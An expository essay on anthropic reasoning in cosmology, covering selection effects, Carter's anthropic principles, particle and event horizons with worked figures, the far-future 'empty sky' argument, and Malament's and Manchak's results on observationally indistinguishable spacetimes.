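# Anthropic reasoning from inside one region of the universe: what an observer can infer about what lies beyond view

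## What an observer can see and how selection shapes evidence

Anthropic reasoning is a branch of the philosophy of science that takes into account that evidence can be collected only where there is someone to collect it. Observers can exist only where conditions permit, and they receive signals only from places near enough for signals to have reached them. Philosophers and cosmologists study what such observers may conclude about the rest of the universe, such as whether life is common elsewhere or whether distant regions resemble their own. The word "anthropic" comes from the Greek for "human being", but the reasoning applies to any intelligent observer. Brandon Carter, the astrophysicist who introduced the term in the 1970s, later regretted choosing it.

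### Light, expansion and the early universe

Sunlight takes about eight minutes to travel the 93 million miles to Earth, according to NASA, so a person who looks up at noon sees the Sun as it was at 11:52. If the Sun had gone dark at 11:55, nobody on Earth could have known before 12:03. An observer's past light cone is the set of events from which light could have reached them by a given moment. At noon, that person's past light cone includes events on the Sun up to 11:52 but not those of the next eight minutes. Slower signals can also arrive from events inside the cone, which is how a rock can carry information about the Earth's remote past. The name comes from a diagram that shows space as a flat plane and time as the vertical axis, where the paths of the incoming light form a cone with the observer at its tip.

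The delay grows with distance. Fraknoi's *Light As A Cosmic Time Machine* lists it as 4.3 years for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and 2.5 million years for the Andromeda Galaxy. Cosmologists often use "observable universe" to mean the past light cone of the Earth now and everything inside it. Butterfield adopts this usage in *On Under-determination in Cosmology* (2014) and notes that it includes microscopic events that no human could detect in practice. But the cone excludes the present state of everything that is not here, and any place so remote that its light has not had time to arrive since the expansion of the universe began. How far away such places are depends on which of several kinds of horizon one means.

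Space is expanding, which means that the distances between galaxies too far apart for gravity to hold them together all grow in the same proportion over time. Cosmologists track this expansion with a scale factor, a number that doubles when all these distances double. The expansion has no centre, since observers in any galaxy would see distant galaxies receding from them. Tracing the expansion back in time leads to a very hot and dense early state, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017) describes as the starting point of the standard model of cosmology.

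In that early state, free electrons scattered light and made the universe opaque. When the universe had cooled to a few thousand degrees, electrons and nuclei combined into atoms and the light could travel freely. This light, called the cosmic microwave background, is the oldest that anyone can see, and it still arrives from every direction. The expansion of the universe has stretched its wavelength by a factor of about 1,100 and cooled it to less than three degrees above absolute zero. Apart from an effect of the Earth's motion, its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000.

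Inflation is a proposed burst of exponential expansion at a still earlier time, driven by a field whose nature physicists do not know. It would have left a nearly flat and uniform universe with slight variations in density, from which galaxies later grew. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) explain in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that theories of inflation suggest the observable universe may be one small domain of a much larger whole, in which the effective laws of physics have different parameters in different regions.

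### Bayes' theorem and the fishing net

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising one's confidence in a theory when new data come in. For a theory T and data D it reads

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

Here P(T) is the prior, the probability one gave the theory before seeing the data. P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(D) is the average of the likelihoods over all the rival theories, weighted by their priors. P(T | D) is the posterior, the revised probability of the theory.

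Suppose a biologist is weighing two hypotheses about a large pond. Either none of its fish are shorter than six inches, or half of them are. She gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. She then draws three fish at random, and all three are longer than six inches. The likelihood of this catch is 1 under the first hypothesis and (1/2)³ = 1/8 under the second. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 8/9.

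Now suppose that her net lets through any fish under six inches. Any three fish she catches will be long, whichever hypothesis is true, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior stays at 1/2. Catching three hundred more fish with the same net would not change it. Data can change the relative probability of two hypotheses only if the data are more probable under one than the other.

The net comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Broad reported in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that Eddington thought a fisherman who noticed his mesh could work out the minimum size of his catch without examining any fish. He thought one could likewise deduce the fundamental laws of physics from the way human senses and intellects work. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, his imaginary fish expert also declares that whatever the net cannot catch "isn't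 fish". Anthropic reasoning doesn't depend on either claim. Someone using it assumes that the small fish are as real as the large ones and asks how many there might be, given the mesh.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin, quoted by Azhar and colleagues, defines a selection effect as a feature of what one observes that comes from the circumstances or means of observing and is not intrinsic to the object. Instruments produce many such effects, and so does survival. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an investor who studies a century of share prices. The best records come from the American and British exchanges, partly because wars and revolutions destroyed exchanges elsewhere, so those records may well make shares look like a better investment than they are. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for a bias with a more general source,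 the fact that evidence can be collected only where observers exist.

Life on Earth is the standard example. We cannot infer that intelligent life arises easily on Earth-like planets from the fact that it arose on ours. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe contains 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, and that intelligent life develops on either one in ten of them or one in ten billion. Under both hypotheses, we should expect some planets to be inhabited, and every observer will trace her origins to a planet where intelligent life arose. Our observation is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses and does not favor either.

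The argument assumes that life arises somewhere under both hypotheses. If the universe held only a million Earth-like planets, the chance of any intelligent life arising under the "one in ten billion" hypothesis would be about one in 10,000, and the existence of even one observer would count heavily against that hypothesis. What an observer can infer from life on Earth therefore depends on the size of the universe, much of which she cannot see.

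More data of the same kind would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepath who asks every intelligent being in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They all answer yes, and the telepath learns nothing about how easily life develops unless she also knows how many replied or how many planets there are.

Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, instead take the evidence to be that life evolved on this particular planet, which is far more probable if life develops easily. Bostrom rejects this description. There is good reason to agree with him, because nobody chose the Earth in advance and then checked it for life. Anyone able to check had to start from an inhabited planet. This still leaves open whether we should consider a hypothesis more probable just because it implies that more observers exist.

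### Carter's weak anthropic principle

Carter named this kind of correction in September 1973, at a symposium in Kraków for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth, and published the talk the following year as *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. Carter accepted the lesson of Copernicus that one must not gratuitously assume a privileged central position, but argued against a stronger dogma that had grown out of it, that the human situation cannot be special in any way. Life needs particular temperatures and chemical surroundings, and the universe changes with time and varies from place to place, so observers will not turn up at random times and places. Under the weak anthropic principle, scientists must allow for this. Carter wrote that our location is necessarily "privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence ...". Ellis (2011) stresses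 in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* that "location" here covers time as well as space.

Carter's main illustration came from the physicist Robert Dicke. The age of the universe is about 10⁶⁰ in units built from the basic constants of nature, and a typical star contains, within a few powers of ten, 10⁶⁰ protons and neutrons. Paul Dirac thought such matches called for new physics. Because the universe keeps getting older, a match like this could hold only in one era unless something else changed with it, so Dirac proposed that gravity weakens over time.

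Dicke replied in 1961 that physicists could not have made the comparison in just any era. Life seems to need heavy elements, which form inside stars, so there could be no observers until stars had made them. Much later, few stars will still be producing much energy. Observers should therefore expect to find the universe roughly as old as the lifetime of an ordinary star. Standard stellar physics puts that lifetime, in the same units, at about one divided by the cube of the proton's mass, which is the same large number. Conventional theory could therefore have predicted the coincidence. Dirac's account, unlike Dicke's, required gravity to weaken over time, which physicists could test. Carter reports in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, a contribution to a 2004 colloquium, that later work went rather conclusively against such weakening.

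The same 1974 paper contains a strong anthropic principle, which holds that the universe and its fundamental parameters must allow observers to exist at some stage. The word "must" has caused much confusion. Carter summarized the principle by adapting Descartes, *cogito ergo mundus talis est* ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"), which makes it an inference from the fact that observers exist. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) states that Carter was not proposing that human existence causes the properties of the universe, or that a divine being was involved. Carter thought that turning the inference into an explanation would require a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with different constants, only some of which contain observers. He regarded that as a last resort.

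Other writers used the name "anthropic principle" for claims about purpose. In an influential 1986 book, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler discussed a reading on which someone designed the universe to produce observers. They also set out John Wheeler's participatory principle, on which observers are needed to bring the universe into being, and added a final principle of their own, on which intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out. Ellis judges that the participatory and final versions somewhat discredited an otherwise fine book and have since faded into obscurity. Carter called the design reading a "finality principle" and said that it contradicted the original intention. Bostrom, in *Anthropic Principles*, observes that selection among many varied regions offers a rival explanation for the facts that are supposed to point to a designer.

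The philosopher John Leslie argued that even a tautology can help explain something. His point applies to the weak principle, which can look empty without a claim about purpose, since observers can obviously find themselves only where observers can exist. In his example, the fact that three fours make twelve helps explain why a wood is dangerous if three groups of four lions went in and only eleven lions came out. Such explanations also depend on further facts, which are the count of the lions in Leslie's case and the physics of stars in Dicke's. In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2025) give the principle a similarly modest reading, as a warning about selection effects.

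### What exists somewhere and what an observer finds here

Cosmological theories describe the universe as if from outside. The probability a theory gives to a state of the whole universe is a third-person probability, a term Srednicki and Hartle (2009) use in *Science in a Very Large Universe*. The probability it gives to what a particular observer will find is a first-person probability. If 99 percent of planets are lifeless, a planet picked at random is probably lifeless, but an observer has zero chance of finding that she evolved on one. Hartle and Hertog (2015), in *The Observer Strikes Back*, conclude that anthropic selection follows automatically from calculating first-person probabilities, because the calculation conditions on the presence of an observer.

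First-person and third-person probabilities also add up differently. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, considers a universe with 1,000 regions, which can be read as having one set of data in one region and another set in the other 999. Both sets certainly exist, so each has a third-person probability of 1. An observer sees only one of them, so her first-person probabilities must sum to 1, and Page finds it reasonable to put them at 0.001 and 0.999.

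In a small universe the difference hardly matters, because nobody's data are likely to occur twice. In a very large one it threatens our ability to test theories. Srednicki and Hartle illustrate this with a model universe that runs through many cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only some are. Suppose, as an example, that there are 10,000 cycles, each with a 1 percent chance of containing an observer, and that 1,000 of them are red on the second theory. The probability that at least one observer sees red is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996, on the second theory, and even closer to 1 on the first. Knowing only that someone sees red therefore barely distinguishes the theories.

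"Red is what I find here" may be stronger evidence. If the observer can regard herself as equally likely to be any of the observers who exist, the probability that she sees red is 1 on the first theory and 1/10 on the second, so her observation favours the first by ten to one. This result depends on the typicality assumption, which is that she should reason as if she were chosen at random from some set of observers. Neither theory contains this assumption, and it remains in dispute.

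### Missing data and biased data

Astronomers see the universe only on or within their past light cone and from one vantage point. *Theoretical Cosmology* (2019) raises the possibility that, for some hypotheses, they will reach the limit of what observation can supply in the foreseeable future. Better telescopes can detect fainter light, but none from outside the cone. To infer anything about the regions beyond, astronomers need a premise that connects those regions to the ones they see, such as a well-tested theory or the assumption that the universe is on average the same everywhere and in every direction.

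Selection distorts the data that observers do receive. Bostrom's telepath can question every intelligent being in the cosmos, unrestricted by a light cone, but her survey still cannot show how easily life develops. For that, she needs to know how the presence of observers depends on what she is trying to measure, as Dicke worked out for the age of the universe. Data can also be missing without being biased in this way. The arrangement of galaxies just beyond view is unknown, but there is no obvious reason why the existence of people on Earth should have favoured one arrangement over another.

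Both difficulties can affect evidence about a single quantity, such as the cosmological constant. This term in Einstein's equations speeds up the expansion of space when it is positive, and too large a value would prevent stars from forming. If the constant differs from region to region, an observer who measures a small value in her own region cannot see the values in the others. Even if reports reached her from every inhabited region, they would all give values small enough for stars to form, and she would still not know how many regions had no stars.

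## Cosmic horizons and the limits they set

A universe that had a beginning would limit what its inhabitants could see even if it did not expand. Suppose it began ten billion years ago. No signal could have reached anyone in it from more than ten billion light years away, and that limit would move outward by one light year every year.

Reports from distant observers cannot show us anything beyond our own horizon. *A Thousand Problems in Cosmology* (2013) poses a puzzle about a colleague six billion light years from Earth who can see places we cannot and sends us reports. If the universe is ten billion years old, a report that arrives today left six billion years ago, when the universe was four billion years old and she could see only four billion light years. Her report therefore covers nothing more than ten billion light years from us, which is as far as we can already see.

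If the same universe were going to end in ten billion years, there would also be a limit on how much of the present anyone could ever see. Light from an event happening today more than ten billion light years away would not arrive before the end. Our universe appears to have limits of both kinds, but its expansion makes them harder to calculate.

### Adding up the path of a light ray

While light travels, the space it has already crossed keeps expanding. Let a(t) be the scale factor at time t, set to 1 today. In a short interval dt, light covers a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. The expansion has since stretched that distance to c dt/a(t). A light year crossed when the scale factor was one half is therefore two light years long today. The sum of these stretched distances is the comoving distance to the source, which is how far away it is now.

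The particle horizon is the sum over the whole history of the expansion up to the present time t₀:

particle horizon = ∫ c dt/a(t), from t = 0 to t = t₀.

It gives the distance today of the farthest matter from which any signal can have reached us. Light could not travel freely until about 380,000 years after the start, a moment written t_ls for "last scattering". The visual horizon leaves out everything before then:

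visual horizon = ∫ c dt/a(t), from t = t_ls to t = t₀.

Neutrinos and gravitational waves could in principle carry information from earlier times than light can. The universe was transparent to neutrinos from about one second after the beginning, according to Davis (2026) in *The Expanding Universe*, and gravitational waves could date from even earlier.

The event horizon looks forward. It adds up the distance that light leaving now can cover in all the time to come:

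event horizon = ∫ c dt/a(t), from t = t₀ to t = ∞.

If something happens today beyond this distance, we will never see it.

Any of these sums that runs back to the beginning or on for ever may be infinite, in which case the corresponding horizon does not exist. Ellis and Uzan (2014), in *Causal structures in inflation*, work out the conditions for a scale factor that grows as tⁿ. The particle horizon is finite only if n is less than 1, and the event horizon only if n is greater than 1. In a flat universe that contains only matter, n is 2/3. Its particle horizon is 3ct₀, three times the distance light would have covered without expansion, and it has no event horizon, so an observer who waited long enough would see any event. A positive cosmological constant eventually makes the expansion exponential, and the pieces c dt/a(t) then shrink so quickly that their sum is finite even over infinite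 time, so there is an event horizon. Our universe can have both horizons because it behaved much like the matter-only case for billions of years and now seems to be approaching the exponential one.

A change of clock makes the geometry simpler. Conformal time, written η, advances by dt/a(t) whenever ordinary time advances by dt. It ran fast when the universe was small, and in the far future it slows to a halt at a final value η_max. Light covers the same comoving distance in every unit of conformal time. On a graph with comoving distance in light years along the bottom and conformal time in years up the side, every light ray heading directly towards or away from us is therefore a straight line at 45 degrees. A galaxy that moves only with the expansion is a vertical line. With η₀ for the conformal time today, the integrals reduce to simple arithmetic:

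particle horizon = cη₀

event horizon = c(η_max − η₀).

Such a graph hides true distances. Matter near the bottom appears widely spread out, though it was actually packed closely together.

### How much we have already seen

Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, calculate these quantities for the standard model of cosmology. They take space to be flat, with matter supplying 31 percent of the energy density and the cosmological constant 69 percent. Under these assumptions, the universe is 13.8 billion years old, η₀ is 47.10 billion years and η_max is 63.69 billion years.

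| Boundary | Distance today (billions of light years) |
|---|---|
| Particle horizon | 47.10 |
| Farthest matter from which a signal can ever reach us | 63.69 |
| Event horizon | 16.59 |
| Hubble radius, where recession reaches the speed of light | 14.46 |

The ratio of the first two distances determines how much of the universe has yet to come into view. In flat space, a sphere's volume grows as the cube of its radius, and (47.10/63.69)³ is about 0.40, so the region from which signals can already have reached us makes up about 40 percent of the comoving volume from which they ever can. The amount of matter in view will never grow by more than a factor of about 2.5.

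The calculation leaves out radiation, which dominated the universe for roughly its first 30,000 years. Including it at the density Davis gives shortens both distances by about 0.8 billion light years and leaves the proportion at 40 percent. Inflation is a bigger uncertainty. It would have lengthened the particle horizon, but nobody knows by how much because nobody knows how long it lasted. It doesn't affect the visual horizon, which is calculated from a time long after inflation ended. The visual horizon is between 45 and 46 billion light years away, and the same comparison gives 39 percent for the matter we can see by light.

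The event horizon is much nearer than the particle horizon because we see distant galaxies by light that left them long ago, and light leaving them now may never reach us. For a galaxy that is 20 billion light years away today, the last light that can ever reach us left at a conformal time of 63.69 − 20 = 43.69 billion years, or about three billion years ago in ordinary time. However long we watch, we will never see the galaxy older than it was then. *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* compares such a galaxy to an object falling into a black hole, whose image fades from view at a finite age. The galaxy still remains within the particle horizon, since Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin point out that matter never leaves that horizon once inside it, and that it is therefore a mistake to speak of galaxies entering it and later leaving.

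The event horizon and the 64-billion-light-year limit both depend on how the universe expands in the future, and the figures for them assume that the cosmological constant is constant. Some recent data suggest that it is not. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) combines a large survey of galaxy positions with supernovae and the microwave background, and fits a simple model in which dark energy, whatever is speeding up the expansion, has recently begun to weaken. In this model there is a 93.8 percent probability that the lowest energy of the underlying field is negative, in which case the expansion would eventually reverse and the universe would collapse. That percentage depends on the model, the chosen data and the priors. If the universe does collapse, the sum for the event horizon has to stop at a finite time, and both limits will differ from the figures given here. The present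 particle horizon depends only on the past, so a future collapse would not change it.

Space might, however, be finite and small enough for light to have travelled all the way round it. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* notes that we could then see everything there is, including our own galaxy at earlier times.

### Galaxies that recede faster than light

In a uniformly expanding universe, a galaxy recedes at a speed proportional to its distance: v = HD, where H is the Hubble parameter, the growth rate of the scale factor divided by the scale factor. The speed equals that of light at the distance c/H, which is the radius of the Hubble sphere. This sphere is not the edge of the visible universe, but Davis and Lineweaver, in *Expanding Confusion*, list many statements by professional astronomers that confuse the two or could lead readers to confuse them.

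Light that sets out towards us from beyond the Hubble sphere at first gets farther away. It moves at speed c past the matter around it, but the expansion carries that matter away from us faster than c. However, H has been falling, even while the expansion accelerates, so the Hubble sphere has been growing. If the edge of the sphere moves outward faster than the light does, it overtakes the light, which then begins to approach us.

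Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin calculate that light emitted near the beginning of the universe and arriving today spent its first four billion years getting farther from us, reaching a distance of about 5.85 billion light years before it began to get closer. Davis and Lineweaver find that the matter that emitted the microwave background was receding at about 58 times the speed of light when the light set out, and is receding at about 3.2 times the speed of light now. Any galaxy whose light has stretched to more than about 2.5 times its original wavelength is also receding faster than light today, and astronomers had already observed hundreds of such galaxies when Davis and Lineweaver wrote.

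Recession speeds faster than light don't break the rule that nothing can outrun light. That rule applies to objects passing one another in the same neighbourhood, where no galaxy ever overtakes a light ray. Recession speeds measure how fast the distance between far-apart places grows.

### Whether other regions are out of reach in principle

The difference between the horizons became important in a dispute about whether astronomers could confirm that other universes exist. In *The Cosmic Landscape* (2005), the physicist Leonard Susskind argued that we live in one of a vast number of "pocket universes", most of them hidden behind a cosmic horizon about fifteen billion light years away. He described this horizon as a point of no return exactly like that of a black hole. According to classical physics, nothing from beyond it could ever affect us, and claims about other pocket universes would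 be "metaphysics, not physics".

Susskind thought that quantum physics offers a way to learn about what lies beyond the cosmic horizon. He and others argued that information that falls into a black hole survives, though physicists once thought it was lost for good. If the same reasoning applies to the cosmic horizon, the details of the other pocket universes should be present in "the subtle features of the cosmic radiation" that fills our own.

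In *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, Ellis accepts the reasoning about black holes for the sake of argument but replies that it concerns the wrong horizon. The event horizon resembles a black hole's and limits what we will ever see. The particle horizon limits what astronomers can see today, because light from the other pocket universes has not had time to reach us. If information did emerge from the event horizon, observers would learn of it only as they neared the end of their history, whether that end is infinitely far off or comes in a final collapse. Ellis adds that the microwave background formed in a hot plasma, whose constant collisions would have erased any subtle correlations left from earlier times.

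Susskind's figure of fifteen billion light years also suggests some confusion. That distance is close to the Hubble radius, which is not a point of no return in the standard model. The event horizon is farther out, at 16.59 billion light years, so light that leaves matter fifteen billion light years away today will eventually reach us. We already see matter three times that far away.

Ellis and Uzan later generalized the point, arguing that event horizons play no part in observational cosmology. The position of an event horizon depends on the entire future of the expansion, so nobody can locate one by observation in a finite time. They consider the objection that some calculations trace the seeds of galaxies to radiation associated with an event horizon during inflation, which would mean that such a horizon has had visible effects. They answer that a true event horizon would have required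 inflation to last for ever, whereas in our region it stopped. The seeds can also be derived from quantum fluctuations in an expanding space without mentioning horizons.

Ellis's argument seems right about what anyone can observe now. But event horizons still matter to what observers can know, because they determine whether waiting would reveal more. In a universe of matter alone, every region would eventually come into view, so the particle horizon would be only a temporary obstacle. With a cosmological constant, matter now more than 64 billion light years away will never come into view, except through any faint influence it has on things nearer to us. Ellis's argument is also about evidence for other pocket universes, and gives no reason to think that they do not exist.

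Rees, in *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology*, describes a gradual transition from what is easy to observe to what is absolutely unobservable, with a broad grey area in between. Galaxies too faint for present telescopes still fall within science, since larger telescopes will find them. Beyond those are galaxies past the particle horizon, which no telescope could detect today. By the figures above, a galaxy 60 billion light years away will one day come into view, at least as the matter from which it formed, but one 70 billion light years away never will. The two may be alike in every other respect, and whether we can ever see them depends on how the universe will expand in the distant future. That is a poor reason to call one of them real and the other meaningless, but any case for the second must always rest on theory.

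### Astronomers in an empty sky

Accelerating expansion also removes evidence that observers once had. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) ask what astronomers would conclude if they lived much later than we do. Gravity will merge the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, into a single galaxy. Within about 100 billion years, all other galaxies will have passed beyond the event horizon, and the light still arriving from them will eventually become too faint and too stretched to detect. Astronomers living after that would see one galaxy in empty and apparently unchanging space, which is roughly what many astronomers believed in 1900.

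Astronomers in the far future could not rely on any of the main clues to the Big Bang. They would see no receding galaxies to reveal the expansion. After 100 billion years, the microwave background would have a typical wavelength of about one metre and would be about a trillion times weaker. Before the universe reached 50 times its present age, the wavelength would be so long that the thin ionized gas in their own galaxy would block the radiation. The chemical evidence would also be hard to interpret. Helium made up about a quarter of the ordinary matter that came out of the Big Bang, but many generations of stars could raise the proportion to 60 percent. They would also destroy most of the deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that now provides the clearest test.

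General relativity led Georges Lemaître to an expanding universe in the 1920s, but it would probably not lead the later astronomers there. Lemaître's argument assumed that matter is spread uniformly, since a uniform universe full of matter cannot easily stand still. They would have every reason to reject that assumption, because all the matter they could see would be in one place. General relativity allows an isolated island of stars to exist for a time in empty space. From the ages of its stars they could work out that their island had not existed for ever, but Krauss and Scherrer think it unlikely that they would trace it back to a Big Bang. Nor would they suspect that dark energy exists, although within their horizon it would outweigh matter by about a trillion to one.

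Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replies that the sky would not be quite empty. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way occasionally flings out a star fast enough to escape the galaxy, perhaps once every 100,000 years, and Loeb expects this to continue in the merged galaxy. At a distance r from the centre, the acceleration of such a star is

−GM/r² + H_v² r.

The first term is the galaxy's inward pull, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass inside r. The second is the outward push of the cosmological constant, where H_v is the expansion rate it would produce alone. The pull weakens with distance while the push grows, and for a galaxy of ten trillion solar masses they balance at about 7.5 million light years. A star moving at 1,000 kilometres a second would reach that distance in about two billion years.

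Beyond that point the star would speed up as it moved away. Much farther out, the stars would recede at speeds proportional to their distances, as galaxies do today. Astronomers could detect the acceleration in the changing colour of a star's light and so measure the cosmological constant. Loeb estimates that for stars ejected from our own galaxy the acceleration is about 30 times too small for the best instruments then expected, but notes that future generations have about a trillion years to improve them.

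Loeb's reply refutes the claim that no observation could reveal the cosmological constant, as long as the galaxy keeps ejecting stars that live long enough to travel that far. It is less conclusive about the Big Bang. Loeb suggests that later astronomers could estimate the density of the early universe from the density of their own galaxy, because a galaxy that collapses out of a uniform background should end up 100 to 200 times denser than the background was. They could also look for the original mixture of elements in stars that contain little processed material, and take the share of ordinary matter in their galaxy as typical of the early universe. These steps are sound if matter was once spread evenly through space, but their own sky would seem to contradict that assumption. They might still accept it if they tried it as a hypothesis and found that it explained several facts at once,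 or if they had inherited our textbooks, as Loeb remarks.

The later astronomers' observations and physics could be sound, and their estimate of their stars' age would be correct. Their mistake would be to treat the emptiness around them as evidence about everything beyond it. The expansion would have carried any other galaxies out of view, so the sky would look empty whether or not they existed. An astronomer who considered other explanations for the empty sky would have reason to leave the question open, and perhaps to look for stray stars.

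We may be in a similar position without knowing it. Krauss and Scherrer describe the present as a very special time, when observers can detect both the expansion and the dark energy that drives it. Astronomers in a universe a tenth as old could not have noticed the dark energy. *The Big Bang, Modern Cosmology and the Fate of the Universe* (2010) discusses the same future but acknowledges that observers at any time may well feel that theirs is special, and that later observers may discover things we cannot yet measure. Davis likewise asks what we are missing because of when we live. The example shows that a true assumption about the whole universe can look false to careful observers in every direction they can look. It also weakens arguments from what we fail to see, though it does not cast doubt on the expansion or on anything else for which we have positive evidence.

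## Universes that no observer could tell apart

An ant on an endless flat sheet of paper, able to survey only the 10,000 square feet around it, could not tell its sheet from one rolled into a cylinder a mile in circumference. Rolling paper does not stretch it, so every small patch keeps the same geometry. Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, uses this comparison to introduce some theorems about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The ant is worse off than the astronomers of the far future. They lack evidence that earlier astronomers had, whereas no ant anywhere on the sheet has the evidence needed to tell the two shapes apart.

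General relativity describes a universe as a spacetime, the collection of all past, present and future events, with a geometry that fixes the distances and durations between neighbouring events. The theory's central equation is local, meaning that it relates the curvature of spacetime at each event to the matter there. It allows many ways for the neighbourhoods to join into a whole. Two spacetimes are isometric if their events can be paired off so that every distance and duration agrees. Physicists treat isometric spacetimes as the same universe.

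### Glymour's and Malament's examples

In 1977 the philosopher Clark Glymour described pairs of universes that differ as wholes but look the same to every observer in either one, even an observer who lives forever and records every signal that arrives. David Malament's *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times*, published in the same volume as Glymour's paper, gives simpler examples.

One of them is a version of de Sitter spacetime, a universe empty except for a positive cosmological constant. To make it easy to picture, Malament gives it a single dimension of space, which closes up into a circle. With x for the position around the circle, from 0 to 2π, and units in which light has speed 1, its geometry is

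ds² = dt² − cosh²(t) dx².

The function cosh t equals (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, so the circle shrinks to its smallest size at t = 0 and then grows exponentially. Along a light ray ds is zero, so x changes at the rate 1/cosh t. Over all time, x changes by a total of π, which is half the circle. An immortal observer therefore receives light from at most half the circle on each side, and never sees the same place in two directions.

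Unrolling the circle gives an infinite line with the same geometry. An observer on the line can also see a stretch of at most 2π, so she cannot tell from what she sees whether she lives on the line or the circle. Circles two or three times as long would look the same too. If the original circle contained galaxies, the longer versions would repeat them. Norton compares this to a room between parallel mirrors, except that nobody ever sees two copies of the same galaxy.

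Something similar is possible in three dimensions. If the opposite faces of a cube are joined, whatever leaves through one face comes back through the other. This space has the same geometry in every neighbourhood as an endless stack of identical cubes. We can never see farther than about 64 billion light years, so if the cube were more than 130 billion light years across, we would never see the same galaxy twice, although astronomers can search for repeats on smaller scales.

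In his second example, which does not depend on repetition, Malament cuts strips of two types, A and B, from spacetimes whose geometries differ slightly, and glues them side by side into an endless row. The strips are so wide that no observer can see more than parts of two neighbours. If the same pairs of neighbours occur in two rows, every view in one row also occurs in the other, even when their strips are in quite different orders.

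### Why the definition runs in one direction

Glymour's criterion was symmetric: each universe had to match every view in the other. Malament thought this was stricter than necessary and proposed a weaker relation between a universe M and a universe M′:

A spacetime M is observationally indistinguishable from a spacetime M′ if, for every event x in M, there is an event x′ in M′ whose chronological past, I⁻(x′), is isometric to I⁻(x).

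Here I⁻(x) is the observational past of x, the set of events from which a slower-than-light signal could have reached x. It is the interior of x's past light cone, which is easier to handle mathematically than the interior and surface together. Malament called this relation "weak" observational indistinguishability, but many later writers drop "weak".

The definition is asymmetric because it concerns what the inhabitants of M can know. If every view in M also occurs in M′, they cannot rule out that they live in M′, even if some views in M′ never occur in M. Suppose that M consists only of A strips, while M′ has strips of both types. Nobody in M can rule out M′, but anyone in M′ who sees a B strip knows that she is not in M.

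The relation can hold in one direction only, as an example with time travel shows. Malament starts with Minkowski spacetime, the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity, and cuts two slits in it, one later than the other. He joins their edges so that a traveller who enters the later slit comes out of the earlier one. Observers who live before both slits see only ordinary flat spacetime. Every observer in Minkowski spacetime therefore has a counterpart among them, and cannot be sure that no such route into the past will open later. But in a universe that contains a route into the past, someone who travels along it can observe the whole loop.

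Malament's weaker definition also considers what observers know at particular moments. An immortal observer in Minkowski spacetime would eventually receive signals from everywhere, so that spacetime has no counterpart under Glymour's criterion. But at any given moment, she has still not seen everything. Malament conjectured that nearly every spacetime has a counterpart under his definition, and sketched an argument in which he would string out copies of different observers' pasts like washing on a clothesline and fill the gaps between them with almost any spacetime that joined smoothly.

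### Manchak's theorem

Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved the conjecture and strengthened it. The theorem applies to any smooth four-dimensional spacetime in which past and future are consistently distinct, except those in which some event has the whole of spacetime in its observational past. Manchak calls these spacetimes "causally bizarre" and later named such an event a "God point". A God point's future would lie in its past, so these universes allow time travel.

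The theorem also allows any set of local conditions. A condition is local if two spacetimes always agree on it when every event in each has a neighbourhood that matches some region of the other. Einstein's equation is local, and so are the usual requirements that matter have positive energy. Manchak proved that if M has no God point and satisfies a set C of local conditions, there is another spacetime M′, not isometric to M, such that

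- M′ also satisfies C, and
- M is observationally indistinguishable from M′.

The proof builds M′ out of copies of M.

1. Choose a sequence of events p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on whose observational pasts together cover all of M. Every spacetime has such a sequence. Any event in M then lies in the past of one of the chosen events, and so does everything visible from it.
2. Take an endless supply of complete copies of M. Call half of them display copies, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and the other half buffer copies, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. The job of D₁ is to preserve the past of p₁, the job of D₂ is to preserve the past of p₂, and so on.
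3. In D₁, find a place outside the past of p₁. There must be one, because p₁ is not a God point. Cut a slit there by removing a ball-shaped region of space at a single instant, and cut the same slit in B₁. Join the edges crosswise, so that anything that enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other.
4. Cut a second slit in B₁, this time at a place outside the past of p₂. Cut the same slit in D₂ and join the two in the same way.
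5. Carry on, linking D₂ to B₂, B₂ to D₃ and so on without end.

The buffers are there because each slit has to occupy the same position in both copies it links. A slit that led straight from D₁ to D₂ would have to avoid the pasts of both p₁ and p₂, which together might leave no room for it. With a buffer in between, each slit has only one past to avoid.

For any event in M, everything visible from it lies in the past of some chosen event, say p₇, and D₇ contains that past intact, so the same view occurs in the chain. Local conditions that hold in M also hold in the chain, because every event in the chain has a neighbourhood copied from M. As a whole, however, the chain is quite unlike an ordinary universe, since it contains infinitely many wormholes.

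The theorem therefore remains true even if we assume that the laws of physics we find nearby apply everywhere. The definition also gives each observer the complete geometry of her past, which is much more than real observers know. Malament had already argued that matter doesn't change the result, since one can copy the stars and radiation in each past along with its geometry.

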